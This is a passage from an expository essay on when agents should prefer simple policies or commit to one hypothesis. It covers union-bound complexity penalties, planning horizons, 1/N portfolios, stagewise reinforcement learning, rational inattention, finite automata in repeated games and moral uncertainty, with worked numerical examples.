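For one policy named in advance, 1,000 trials leave at most a 5 per cent chance of an overestimate of 0.04 or more. An agent that picks a policy after seeing all the scores needs a limit on the overestimate that holds for every policy at once. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*). The agent can therefore set a total probability δ of being misled and divide it among the policies.

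Let K(π) be the number of bits in the policy's codeword in some prefix code, and give the policy a share of δ × 2^(−K(π)). By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to a policy's share and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − √((K(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The square root is a penalty that grows with description length. With δ = 0.05 it takes these values:

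| Trials | 10-bit policy | 200-bit policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.02 |

After 1,000 trials, the 200-bit policy has to look about 0.20 better than the 10-bit one before it has the higher guaranteed value. After 100,000 trials, a lead of 0.02 is enough.

This comes closer to an instrumental Occam's razor than anything in the argument from codes alone. The chances of being misled are probabilities, and the agent has only a total of δ to divide among them, whereas utilities have no such fixed total.

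However, the derivation doesn't determine which policies should get the short codewords, because it works for any prefix code that the agent fixes before the trials. The guarantee would be just as valid if the agent gave the shortest codewords to a few elaborate policies that an expert recommends. The ordinary razor for hypotheses also doesn't determine which hypotheses should get short codewords.

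The penalty also corrects for search, so a long policy needs a heavy penalty only if the agent found it by looking through an enormous number of policies of similar length. Suppose a 10-bit policy scores 0.60 over 1,000 trials and a 200-bit policy scores 0.75. The formula guarantees 0.53 for the simple policy and only 0.48 for the complicated one. But if the agent considered only these two policies, it could split δ equally between them, and the penalty would be 0.04 for each. The complicated policy would then be the clear choice, leading by more than six standard errors.

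### Planning less far ahead

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent can find a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. The explanation uses Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with the allowed probability of error divided equally among the policies. Each agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, which gives a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and two when it is 0.5. The agent estimates from limited data how its actions change the state of the world, then follows the policy that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. It therefore commits to a single hypothesis. The paper evaluates that policy with γ at 0.99, even when the agent planned with a smaller γ.

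A shorter horizon, meaning a lower discount factor γ, leaves fewer policies to choose from. For fixed rewards, only some policies can be optimal under at least one model of how actions change the state. When γ is 0, the only such policy, barring ties, is to take the largest immediate reward every time. No policy leaves the set as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's loss that is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from ignoring the distant future, which falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the estimated model, which rises with γ and shrinks as data accumulate.

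They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and two actions. For each world they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from five to fifty random walks of ten steps. The best planning γ averaged less than 0.65 at every size, far below 0.99, and in almost every world it tended to rise with the amount of data. The same pattern appeared in a larger problem, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of games before each move. A moderate search depth always did best, and the best depth grew as the number of simulated games rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

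The experiments are a more convincing guide than the theorem to how much the horizon matters. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, but the theorem allows a loss of up to 98 from the shorter horizon alone when the agent plans with γ at 0.5. In the world that Jiang and colleagues plot, the average losses stayed below five. An agent can choose its horizon by testing each γ on held-out data. When Jiang and colleagues tried this, the agent did nearly as well as with the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

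The result also has little to do with how briefly a policy can be described. A policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each of a million states may require a very long table, but it cannot overfit in this setting because the rewards are known and determine the policy.

### Equal shares

Investment offers the best-known case of a policy that fails because it depends on too many estimates. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and risk. His method requires each asset's average return, its variance, and its covariance with every other asset, or 350 estimates for 25 assets. An investor who puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets needs none of these estimates.

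DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of stock market returns. They fitted each model to a moving window of past months, usually ten years, and recorded its portfolio's return in the following month. No model consistently beat the equal split. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. An earlier version of the study, *1/N* (2006), reports this ratio for sectors of the American market. Markowitz's method had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted to the whole record, including the months used to judge it. On months outside the fitting data, the ratio fell to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the equal split.

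DeMiguel and colleagues illustrate the cause with two nearly identical assets. Each returns 8 per cent a year on average with a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead of 8, Markowitz's method puts 635 per cent of the money into the first asset and takes a short position of 535 per cent in the second. The investor expects this portfolio to return about 14.4 per cent, but its true average return is still 8 per cent, and its volatility is 26 per cent. This is the optimiser's curse with the errors multiplied, because the method bets most heavily on the differences between assets that are most likely to be mistakes.

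More data would eventually solve the problem. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, with parameter values typical of American stocks, Markowitz's method needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

Later work has mostly upheld the finding and clarified when it holds. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. The rival strategies had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from five in the original study, and they won more often when they could use all earlier data. No strategy won across all the data sets and measures. The test used a 10 per cent significance level, so about seven wins could be luck even if no strategy had any real advantage.

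Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive the long waiting times from theory. Assuming that the equal split achieves 85 per cent of the best possible Sharpe ratio, they get 3,205 months for 25 assets and 6,410 for 50. Their formula implies that with ten years of data on 25 assets, Markowitz's method would achieve only about 27 per cent of the best possible ratio. They also prove that the equal split approaches the best portfolio as the number of assets grows, provided that one common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out. The equal split therefore succeeds partly because markets roughly fit this description, and a simple policy would do less well in a field where the best policy looked nothing like an equal split. Yuan and Zhou find that even in the stock market, combining the equal split with an estimated portfolio does better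 than the equal split alone when there are few assets relative to the amount of data.

The equal split is simple, but it is also a hedge, because it does tolerably well whichever asset turns out best. An investor who uses Markowitz's method commits to one hypothesis by planning as if a single set of estimates were true. This result is therefore not evidence for committing to one hypothesis.

### When more data favour a more complex policy

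If the case for a simple policy rests on shortage of data, there should be a point at which the agent has enough data to prefer a more complex one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a formula for that point in the case of learning programs whose policy depends on the parameters of a neural network. They define a generalised posterior over the parameters w,

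p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) × exp(−n Gₙ(w)),

where φ is the prior, n is the number of episodes observed, and Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the policy's regret, here the amount by which its average return falls short of the best available. The regret takes the place that prediction error has in ordinary Bayesian learning.

This posterior favours policies that many different parameter settings can produce. Near a given policy, the volume of settings whose regret is within ε of the local minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets small. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A low λ means that the parameters can vary a good deal without harming the policy, and Elliott and colleagues use it as their measure of complexity. After n episodes the posterior concentrates on settings within about 1/n of the minimum, so the weight of the whole region is roughly exp(−nGₙ) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm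 of this weight is the *free energy*,

F ≈ n Gₙ + λ log n,

and the posterior favours the region where F is lowest. The formula resembles two-part MDL, with regret in place of the bits for the data and λ log n in place of the bits for the hypothesis.

The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. If a simple policy has more regret than a complex one by δG, and the complex policy has the higher coefficient by δλ, the preference switches at the critical size n* where

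n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

For example, a simple policy might have 0.01 more regret per episode than a complex one and a λ that is lower by 5. After 1,000 episodes, the extra regret adds 10 to the simple policy's free energy, but its lower complexity subtracts 34.5, so its posterior weight is much higher. After 10,000 episodes, the extra regret adds 100 and the lower complexity subtracts only 46, so the complex policy has the higher weight. The two effects balance when n = 500 log n, at about 4,200 episodes. The change is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on free energy. A thousand episodes before the crossover, the simple policy has more than 5,000 times the weight of the complex one, and a thousand episodes after it, the complex policy leads by at least the same factor.

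Elliott and colleagues looked for such jumps in a simulation where a network steered a mouse towards cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then switched to heading for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply at each switch, while the average estimate of λ over 25 training runs rose from 28 to 126 and then to 329. When delay reduced the reward by less, so that wandering did less harm, networks took longer to reach the second policy or skipped it, which is broadly the effect a smaller regret gap should have.

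The experiment supports the formula's general picture, in which learning moves in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but it does not test the predicted crossover sizes. The theorem describes the generalised posterior, while the network learned by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between the two is still unknown. Their proof also requires conditions that hold, for example, at the best policies in a world without chance.

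Whether an agent *should* prefer the simpler policy before the crossover depends partly on the units of reward. If a programmer multiplies every reward by ten, the regret gap becomes 0.1 and the crossover falls from about 4,200 episodes to about 280, although the task is the same. The exchange rate between utility and complexity is arbitrary here, as it was in planning as inference.

Estimation error also favours the simpler policy, but less strongly than the posterior does. A complex policy needs finely tuned parameters, and limited data fix them only roughly. Elliott and colleagues show that settings drawn from the posterior around an optimum have an average measured regret about λ/n above that of the optimum. If the same held near both policies in the example, the complex policy's extra loss from imprecision would outweigh its regret advantage of 0.01 only up to about 500 episodes. Between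 about 500 and 4,200 episodes, the posterior would favour the simple region even though settings drawn from the complex one did better on average. Elliott and colleagues treat this preference as a hazard for AI training rather than as advice. If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would have kept seeking the corner when its designer wanted it to seek the cheese.

### The agent that shrinks its estimates

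A Bayesian can reply that none of these penalties is necessary. Suppose that before the trials the agent believes policies of a certain kind have true values that are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the trials measure a policy with a normal error of standard deviation e. If the policy scores x, its expected value given the score is

m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²).

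The agent pulls every score towards m, and pulls noisier scores more strongly. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, the adjusted estimates are free of the curse, however many policies the agent compares. Each adjusted estimate is the policy's average true value given everything the agent has observed, including the other scores, so picking the highest one introduces no bias.

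Shrinking can reverse a ranking. Let m be 0.5 and s be 0.1. A simple policy scores 0.60 with an error of 0.02, and a complicated one scores 0.68 with an error of 0.15. Their adjusted values are about 0.60 and 0.56, so the agent picks the simple policy. The complicated policy loses because its score is unreliable; the calculation doesn't use the policy's length. If its error were also 0.02, its adjusted value would be about 0.67 and it would win. An extra penalty for complexity could then only make the agent's choice worse.

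This reply depends on the prior being right. If the agent in the example wrongly believes that s is 0.3, it adjusts the complicated policy's score only to 0.64 and picks it over the simple one. Something similar happened in the comparison by DeMiguel and colleagues, which included a Bayesian method that shrinks estimated returns towards a common value. This method had a lower Sharpe ratio than the equal split in all but one of the data sets they report, and did only slightly better than Markowitz's original method. They found that it still relied too much on the estimated returns.

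An agent can also learn how much to shrink. *Hierarchical* Bayesian methods estimate the prior from the whole group of options, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler's solution is of this kind. In *Lest we forget*, Barroso and Saxena (2019) take a similar approach to portfolios, measuring the errors in past estimates of returns, variances and correlations and using them to correct new estimates. Their method implicitly starts by treating all assets as alike, which would lead to the equal split, and then moves away from that split as far as past accuracy justifies. For the 50 largest American stocks, losses predicted for one month in a hundred occurred in almost half of all months without the correction and in 0.83 per cent of months with it. The corrected method also had better Sharpe ratios than its rivals in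 most of their tests, so taking the estimates at face value accounted for a good deal of optimisation's failure in earlier studies.

The argument from estimation error therefore applies to agents that rank policies by raw scores, agents that plan inside a single estimated model, and agents whose priors allow for larger differences between policies than really exist. These agents can use a complexity penalty, a shorter horizon or an equal split in place of the shrinkage they failed to apply. The argument does not apply to an agent that has a correct prior and can calculate with it, although such an agent may still need more information and computation to use a complicated policy.

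It also gives little support to committing to one hypothesis. Planning inside a single estimated model is such a commitment, and is one of the reasons the penalty is useful. An agent that averages over many models consistent with its data is less likely to choose a policy for an advantage that appears in only one of them.

The argument would apply to the rescuers with ten listening routines if they believed their drill scores. But if they knew from earlier rescues that such routines save 8.8 miners on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 between routines, they would shrink the winning score of 9.4 to about 8.84 and block neither shaft.

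## When the whole mixture is too costly to carry

An agent with a correct prior needs no complexity penalty if it can do the calculations. But calculation takes up a real agent's time, memory and attention. If the objective accounts for the use of these resources, a simple policy can be the best choice even for an agent that knows exactly what every policy achieves. Whether the simple policy also commits the agent to one hypothesis depends on what the agent uses the resources for.

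### A price on information

One widely used measure charges a policy for how much its actions depend on what the agent observes. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent observes state s, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy then takes action a. The overall frequency of an action is p(a) = Σₛ p(s) π(a | s). The *mutual information* between state and action is

I(S; A) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / p(a)].

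It is zero when the agent behaves the same way in every state, and it rises as the actions become more specific to the state. If information has a price of κ per unit, the agent maximises

Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a | s) U(s, a) − κ I(S; A).

To find the best policy, hold the frequencies p(a) fixed for the moment. In each state, the agent chooses probabilities that sum to one and maximise Σₐ π(a | s) [U(s, a) − κ ln(π(a | s)/p(a))]. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to π(a | s) is the same for every action in use, so U(s, a) − κ ln(π(a | s)/p(a)) is also the same for all of them. Solving for the policy gives

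π(a | s) ∝ p(a) exp(U(s, a)/κ).

The frequencies must also equal the average of this policy over the states. An agent can satisfy both conditions by starting with equal frequencies and alternating between the two formulas, which is called the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*. When κ is small, the exponential dominates and the agent takes the best action in each state. When κ is large, the agent mostly follows its overall action frequencies, whatever the state. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive a rule of this form for people who must spend time or effort studying their options before choosing.

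Suppose that a lamp at the mine always shows correctly which shaft holds the miners, and that it shows A in 80 per cent of emergencies. The crew can block A or block B, with no third option. Reading the lamp takes attention away from other work, so each bit of information has a price in lives. The best policy changes with the price as follows:

| Price per bit | Chance of blocking B when the lamp shows B | Bits used | Lives saved | Lives saved minus cost |
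|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.72 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.71 | 9.99 | 9.28 |
| 2.5 | 75% | 0.40 | 9.41 | 8.41 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.11 | 8.50 | 8.05 |
| 5 or more | 0% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

From five lives per bit upwards, the crew should ignore the lamp and always block A. This threshold follows from the first-order condition that Matějka and McKay give for the action frequencies. An agent that always plays b should continue to do so if, for every other action a,

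Σₛ p(s) exp[(U(s, a) − U(s, b))/κ] ≤ 1.

Here the condition is 0.8 e^(−10/κ) + 0.2 e^(10/κ) ≤ 1, which holds when e^(10/κ) is between 1 and 4. So κ must be at least 7.2 lives per *nat*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is five lives per bit.

The penalty doesn't favour committing to one hypothesis as such, though a crew that always blocks A looks as if it has done so. Suppose the crew can also block neither shaft and save nine, and the lamp shows A and B equally often. Below a penalty of about one life per bit, the best policy follows the lamp at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Above that, the crew should ignore the lamp and block neither shaft. This hedge incurs no penalty because it requires no information about where the miners are.

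People are similarly biased towards habitual actions. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants favoured the keys they pressed most often overall, even when another key was correct. The crew does the same at 2.5 lives per bit, obeying the lamp 99 per cent of the time when it shows A but only 75 per cent when it shows B. Participants' bias was stronger when several images shared a correct key and when they had more to remember, and time pressure made their policies even simpler. Models without a penalty for complexity did not reproduce these patterns.

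Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built the same penalty into a learning program and ran it in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path beside a cliff. Increasing the penalty produced simpler policies and lower returns. Wu and Sims also define a simulated reaction time, which is longer when the policy in the current state differs more from the agent's overall habits. As the penalty increased, simulated reaction times fell in most places but stayed long near the holes and along the cliff edge, where mistakes do more harm. The overall speed-up follows from the definition, so the pattern across locations is more informative. Wu and Sims have not yet compared this pattern with human reaction times.

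They also tested whether simpler policies cope better with change, by switching to a new map every 100 episodes. Programs with a higher penalty on complexity lost less performance at each switch, but they also did worse by the end of each map. They may have seemed more robust partly because they had learned less and so had less performance to lose.

### Choosing something cheaper to learn

An agent that is unsure of the true hypothesis has to learn about it before acting, whereas the crew could already see the lamp and only had to decide whether to use it. Some goals require more learning than others, so *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent choose what to learn. A *learning target* is a rule that gives a desired action, possibly chosen at random, for each hypothesis. The agent picks the target that maximises expected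 utility minus a weight times the mutual information between the hypothesis and the desired action.

The mathematics is the same as before, with hypotheses in place of observed states. If the rescuers have no lamp and give A a weight of 0.8, they need to learn 0.72 bits to be sure of blocking the right shaft. If each bit counts as four lives lost, they should settle for a target that needs only 0.11 bits. If it counts as five or more, they should block A without investigating.

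To apply this, Arumugam and colleagues' program draws a set of hypotheses from the posterior and uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best target. It then picks one of those hypotheses at random and takes an action the target prescribes for that hypothesis. In one simulation, the posterior put the average rewards of three actions at about −1, 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the penalty on information was below 0.1 per nat, the program explored as much as an agent that ignores the penalty. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 10, it gradually dropped the worse actions until it committed to a single policy of choosing the third, which it had selected by averaging over all its hypotheses.

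When the penalty on information rose above 10, its choices became more and more random. Always choosing the third action requires no information, just like choosing at random, but it earns 1 on average instead of 0. Random choice therefore can't be the limit of the objective when the penalty is very large, although Arumugam and colleagues present it that way. The randomness probably comes from the algorithm, which starts with equal frequencies. When the penalty is large, each round changes them very little, so they are still nearly equal when the algorithm stops.

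The objective accounts for the information the agent has to gather, but it also does not include the computation needed to work out the best target, which takes many sampled hypotheses and repeated passes over all of them. This computation may be substantial even when the target takes little information to learn.

### Machines that drop their unused threats

In game theory, a very small penalty for complexity can change which policies are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but if the game repeats forever and players care about their average payoff, each can deter the other by threatening to retaliate. By the *folk theorem*, any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 can then result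 from an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, represents each strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states. Each state specifies the player's move and which state follows each possible move by the opponent. A strategy's complexity is its number of states. Players prefer fewer states only when average payoffs are equal, so they would accept any number of extra states for even a slightly higher payoff.

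Even this tie-break stops the usual strategies from sustaining cooperation. Suppose both players use the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. It needs one state for cooperating and one for punishing. Since nobody defects, neither player ever uses the punishing state, and either could drop it without losing anything. But once one player can only cooperate, the other does better by always defecting. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, fails for the same reason.

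Rubinstein requires each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of the game, so players discard any state they will not use again. This rules out steady cooperation. The remaining outcomes are permanent defection and patterns in which the players take turns exploiting each other. If they simply alternate, each averages 2. A player whose turn it is to defect can threaten to keep defecting until the opponent cooperates. This threat requires no extra state, because it uses one the player needs anyway.

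Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, require only that each machine be the best choice at the start. Cooperation can then survive if the players demonstrate their threats before they cooperate. For example, a two-state machine can open by defecting, cooperate only after the opponent has also defected, and return to its opening state if the opponent defects later. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever, averaging 3. Neither player would do as well with a one-state machine, because always defecting against this machine averages 2.5 and always cooperating averages 0. In general, the equilibrium payoffs lie on two lines, one running from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and the other covering the patterns of taking turns, whereas without the tie-break they would fill an area.

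In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) show that all the payoffs above 1 become possible again if each state subtracts a small amount from a player's payoff and players may choose their machines at random. The players' machines reuse some states for several purposes, and an opponent doesn't know which. Finding out would take a larger machine, whose extra states would subtract more from the opponent's payoff than the information would add.

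A plan to punish is a hedge against an opponent who might defect. It has no expected value in Rubinstein's model, because each player is certain of the other's machine. Suppose instead that a player gives a 1 per cent chance to an opponent who always defects, and otherwise expects a grim one. Being able to stop cooperating then raises the player's average payoff by 0.01, so the punishing state is worth keeping if maintaining it lowers that payoff by less than 0.01. If maintaining a plan lowers the payoff even slightly, an agent will drop plans for contingencies it considers impossible, but a small probability can be enough reason to keep them.

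### When a hedge is worth its cost

These models suggest a general condition for commitment. Let C(π) be the cost of finding, storing and carrying out a policy, in the same units as utility. An agent should prefer the committed policy πₖ to the Bayes-optimal πₘ when

V(w, πₘ) − V(w, πₖ) < C(πₘ) − C(πₖ).

The left side is the loss from committing, and the right side is the added burden of hedging. Committing is reasonable when the benefit of hedging is smaller than that burden.

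To use this condition directly, an agent would have to find the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the work it was hoping to avoid. A cruder test avoids the problem. Let ε be the total weight of all the hypotheses except k, and let R be the most that a choice of policy could matter under any of them. Hedging cannot gain anything if k is true, because πₖ is already the best policy for k. If another hypothesis is true, hedging gains at most R. Therefore

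V(w, πₘ) − V(w, πₖ) ≤ εR.

In the original mine case, with A at 0.8, ε is 0.2 and R is ten lives, so hedging can gain at most two lives. It actually gains one. If working out the hedge would take more than two lives' worth of effort, the rescuers can skip it and commit to A.

An elaborate hedge may be too hard to remember and carry out, but the agent should still look for simple ones. "Block neither" is as simple as "block A", and saves one more life in expectation when the probability of A is 0.8.

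An agent that commits to one hypothesis can also switch to another later. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who can't calculate the mixture and works with one model at a time. At each step, the forecaster compares the current model with one alternative and keeps whichever has the higher posterior weight. This requires only the ratio of the two weights, so the forecaster doesn't have to add up the weights of all the models. If the list of models is finite and the search keeps returning to each of them, the forecasts become increasingly likely to be close to the mixture's. Laskey's guarantee gives little information about how long this takes, and evaluating a new model requires a record of all the past data. The guarantee also covers only forecasts, not actions, so a forecaster who acts on the current model in the meantime can still make a very serious mistake.

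People often rely on a single model even when using two would be easy. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) gave participants a signal about an unknown fact and two models that might have produced it. They also told participants what each model implied, so participants only had to weight the two. About a third of the stated beliefs used only the model that fitted the signal best, and 8 per cent matched Bayes' rule. In a follow-up where participants had to make an effort to reveal each model's prediction, they revealed both in 84 per cent of the tasks, yet 44 per cent of the guesses followed only the better-fitting model. The effort of revealing the second prediction therefore can't explain most of these choices. Weighting the models also takes some effort, but many participants may have believed that picking the better one was the right method.

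### A full belief and a simple decision

Statisticians can simplify a decision without changing their beliefs. Dennis Lindley's *The Choice of Variables in Multiple Regression* (1968) treats choosing which measurements to use for a prediction as a decision with costs. The statistician keeps the full posterior over the effect of every measurement, and leaves one out if it isn't worth collecting, even if they believe it has an effect.

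Richard Hahn and Carlos Carvalho (2015), in *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection in Bayesian Linear Models*, first fit a model with all the variables, then look for a short formula that predicts nearly as well. The best formula minimises the average prediction error under the full posterior plus a penalty for each variable it uses. The statistician can then see how much accuracy each shorter formula loses, and how uncertain that loss is.

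Suppose a patient's risk is the sum of two test results, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A clinic wants to use only the first test. The best short formula multiplies the first result by 1.9, because that result also carries information about the second. This formula misses only 5 per cent of the variation in risk. The clinic's statistician has left the second test out of the formula but still believes it matters. If the clinic moves to a population in which the two results are unrelated, the statistician can use the full model to see that the formula needs changing. Someone who had concluded that the second test was irrelevant would have no reason to check.

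Someone still has to calculate the mixture. The short formula helps when one person can calculate the full posterior once and many others can use the formula afterwards.

Sometimes the simplification loses nothing. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) calls a compressed summary of the agent's information exactly action-sufficient if using it never changes the chosen action. In the original mine case, rescuers about to act only need to know whether the weight on A is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between. But if they expect another report, they should keep the exact weight. One further report of knocking raises a weight of 0.6 to about 0.86, where blocking neither shaft is still best, but it raises 0.8 to 0.94, where blocking A is best.

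### Treating a proposition as settled

Philosophers have considered whether a person with limited time may take an uncertain proposition for granted. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, Michael Bratman (1992) distinguishes believing something from *accepting* it, which means using it as a fixed point when deciding what to do. He gives the example of a chair and a tall ladder that he thinks are equally likely to be in good condition. It makes sense to sit on the chair without checking it, but to check the ladder before climbing. He is equally confident in both, but what he accepts depends on the danger. In earlier work on intention, Bratman gives plans a similar role. People usually don't reconsider a settled plan without a reason, which saves time and lets others rely on them.

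In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder (2014) hold that believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in reasoning, because people can't weigh every possible error each time they act. People can override this default when a mistake would be serious.

Justin Dallmann's *When Obstinacy Is a Better (Cognitive) Policy* (2017) extends the argument to learning. Processing new evidence takes attention and memory that a person could use for other evidence. Dallmann argues that in many normal circumstances it is better not to update on questions for which one already has a lot of evidence, and to save the effort for questions that are still open.

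The obvious objection to acting on one hypothesis is that the stakes may be high. A driver who takes it for granted that no car is coming will speed through a blind crossing, however bad a collision would be. No fixed level of confidence solves this, because a large enough possible loss can outweigh even a small probability of error. A proposition is safe to take for granted only if the bound εR, the probability of error times the largest possible loss, is smaller than the effort saved.

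This makes the defence look circular, because people must think about the possible error to decide whether they may ignore it. Ross and Schroeder can reply that people don't calculate the stakes each time. A warning sign, a steep drop or a large sum of money is enough to interrupt the default. Noticing such cues takes much less effort than weighing every possibility, so the reply works where dangers come with reliable cues. Relying on cues doesn't protect people from a danger that looks like an ordinary situation.

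Going back to uncertainty is also hard. Julia Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019) considers the proposal that people switch between treating something as settled and treating it as uncertain by a procedure much like Bayesian updating. Staffel objects that this procedure would be too complicated to simplify anything, and argues that easier methods can leave people's attitudes inconsistent. The rescuers would have this problem if they replaced a weight of 0.94 on A with 1. Under Bayes' rule, a weight of 1 stays at 1 unless something happens that was impossible under A. To reopen the question, they would need to have stored the old weight, so taking A for granted would save them calculation but not memory.

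Small chances of error can also add up. If a plan assumes 100 independent propositions and each is 99 per cent certain, the chance that all are true is only about 37 per cent. Checking the stakes of each proposition separately would miss the danger if the errors do harm mainly in combination.

### Values without a common scale

So far, all the hypotheses have used the same units of utility. This may not be possible under *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.6 to a theory that ranks acts by their effects on welfare and 0.4 to one that puts duties first. Breaking a promise in order to help a stranger is one unit better than keeping it on the first theory and one unit worse on the second. If the units are equal, breaking the promise has the higher average value. If one unit of duty is worth ten units of welfare, keeping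 it does. Neither theory includes a rate for converting one unit into the other.

The usual analogue of hedging is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. The agent multiplies the value each theory gives an act by the theory's probability, then adds up the results. The proof that hedging is never worse than committing relied on such a sum. If the theories have no common scale, the sum has no definite value and the proof does not apply. The agent then doesn't need limited computing power as a reason to commit, because even unlimited computing power would not give the sum a definite value.

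Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman (2014), in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*, propose that a conscientious person should do what the most probable moral theory permits. This doesn't require comparing units between theories. They argue that it also keeps choices consistent over time, unlike the rule of choosing the act most likely to be right. Suppose three equally probable theories rank acts X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Someone who always sided with the majority could pay a little for each swap and end up with the original act and less money.

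One objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how wrong an act would be if another theory were true. A person might be 51 per cent sure that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49 per cent sure that it is a terrible wrong. Gustafsson and Torpman can answer that "slightly" and "terrible" belong to different theories, so the objection assumes the common scale that they reject. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord think that values can often be compared across theories. Where they can't, the three would still take account of several theories, for example by adjusting each theory's values to have the same statistical spread.

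The favourite also depends on how one counts theories. Splitting the welfare theory into two versions with a weight of 0.3 each makes the duty theory the favourite. Gustafsson and Torpman count two versions as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. This prevents arbitrary splitting, but real moral theories have many versions that could differ on a choice the person might face, so even the favourite may have a very small probability.

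In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) later described a more serious problem. The rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose someone finds two theories equally probable and expects an argument to make one of them slightly more probable, with an equal chance of it being either one. Act X will then be better than act Y by one unit according to the favoured theory, but worse by ten according to the other. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory will always choose X. Before the argument is heard, on either theory, this plan has an equal chance of gaining one unit or losing ten compared with always choosing Y, an average loss of 4.5 units.

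The example needs no common scale, so a defender of the rule can't dismiss it in the same way. It does depend on the favourite theory changing, since someone who followed the first theory throughout would at least do as well as possible by that theory's standards. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid comparing values between theories have the same problem. This is a reason to find a common scale where possible, though it doesn't show that one exists.

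### Deciding how much to simplify

When a person simplifies a decision to save effort, deciding how much to simplify takes effort too. Working out the best way to make that second decision would take more, and so on. Rubinstein avoids the problem by counting the effort of running a strategy but not the effort of finding the best one. Laskey raises it, asking what theory should guide the part of the agent that chooses between models.

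The regress doesn't have to use up all the agent's time. If someone spends an hour on a decision, a tenth as long on how to simplify it, a tenth of that on how to choose a simplification, and so on forever, the total is still less than 67 minutes. But this works only if each question is much quicker to answer than the one before, and it may not be. Finding the best way to simplify a problem can easily be harder than solving it. A person who wants to save effort therefore has to stop at a rule that is good enough.

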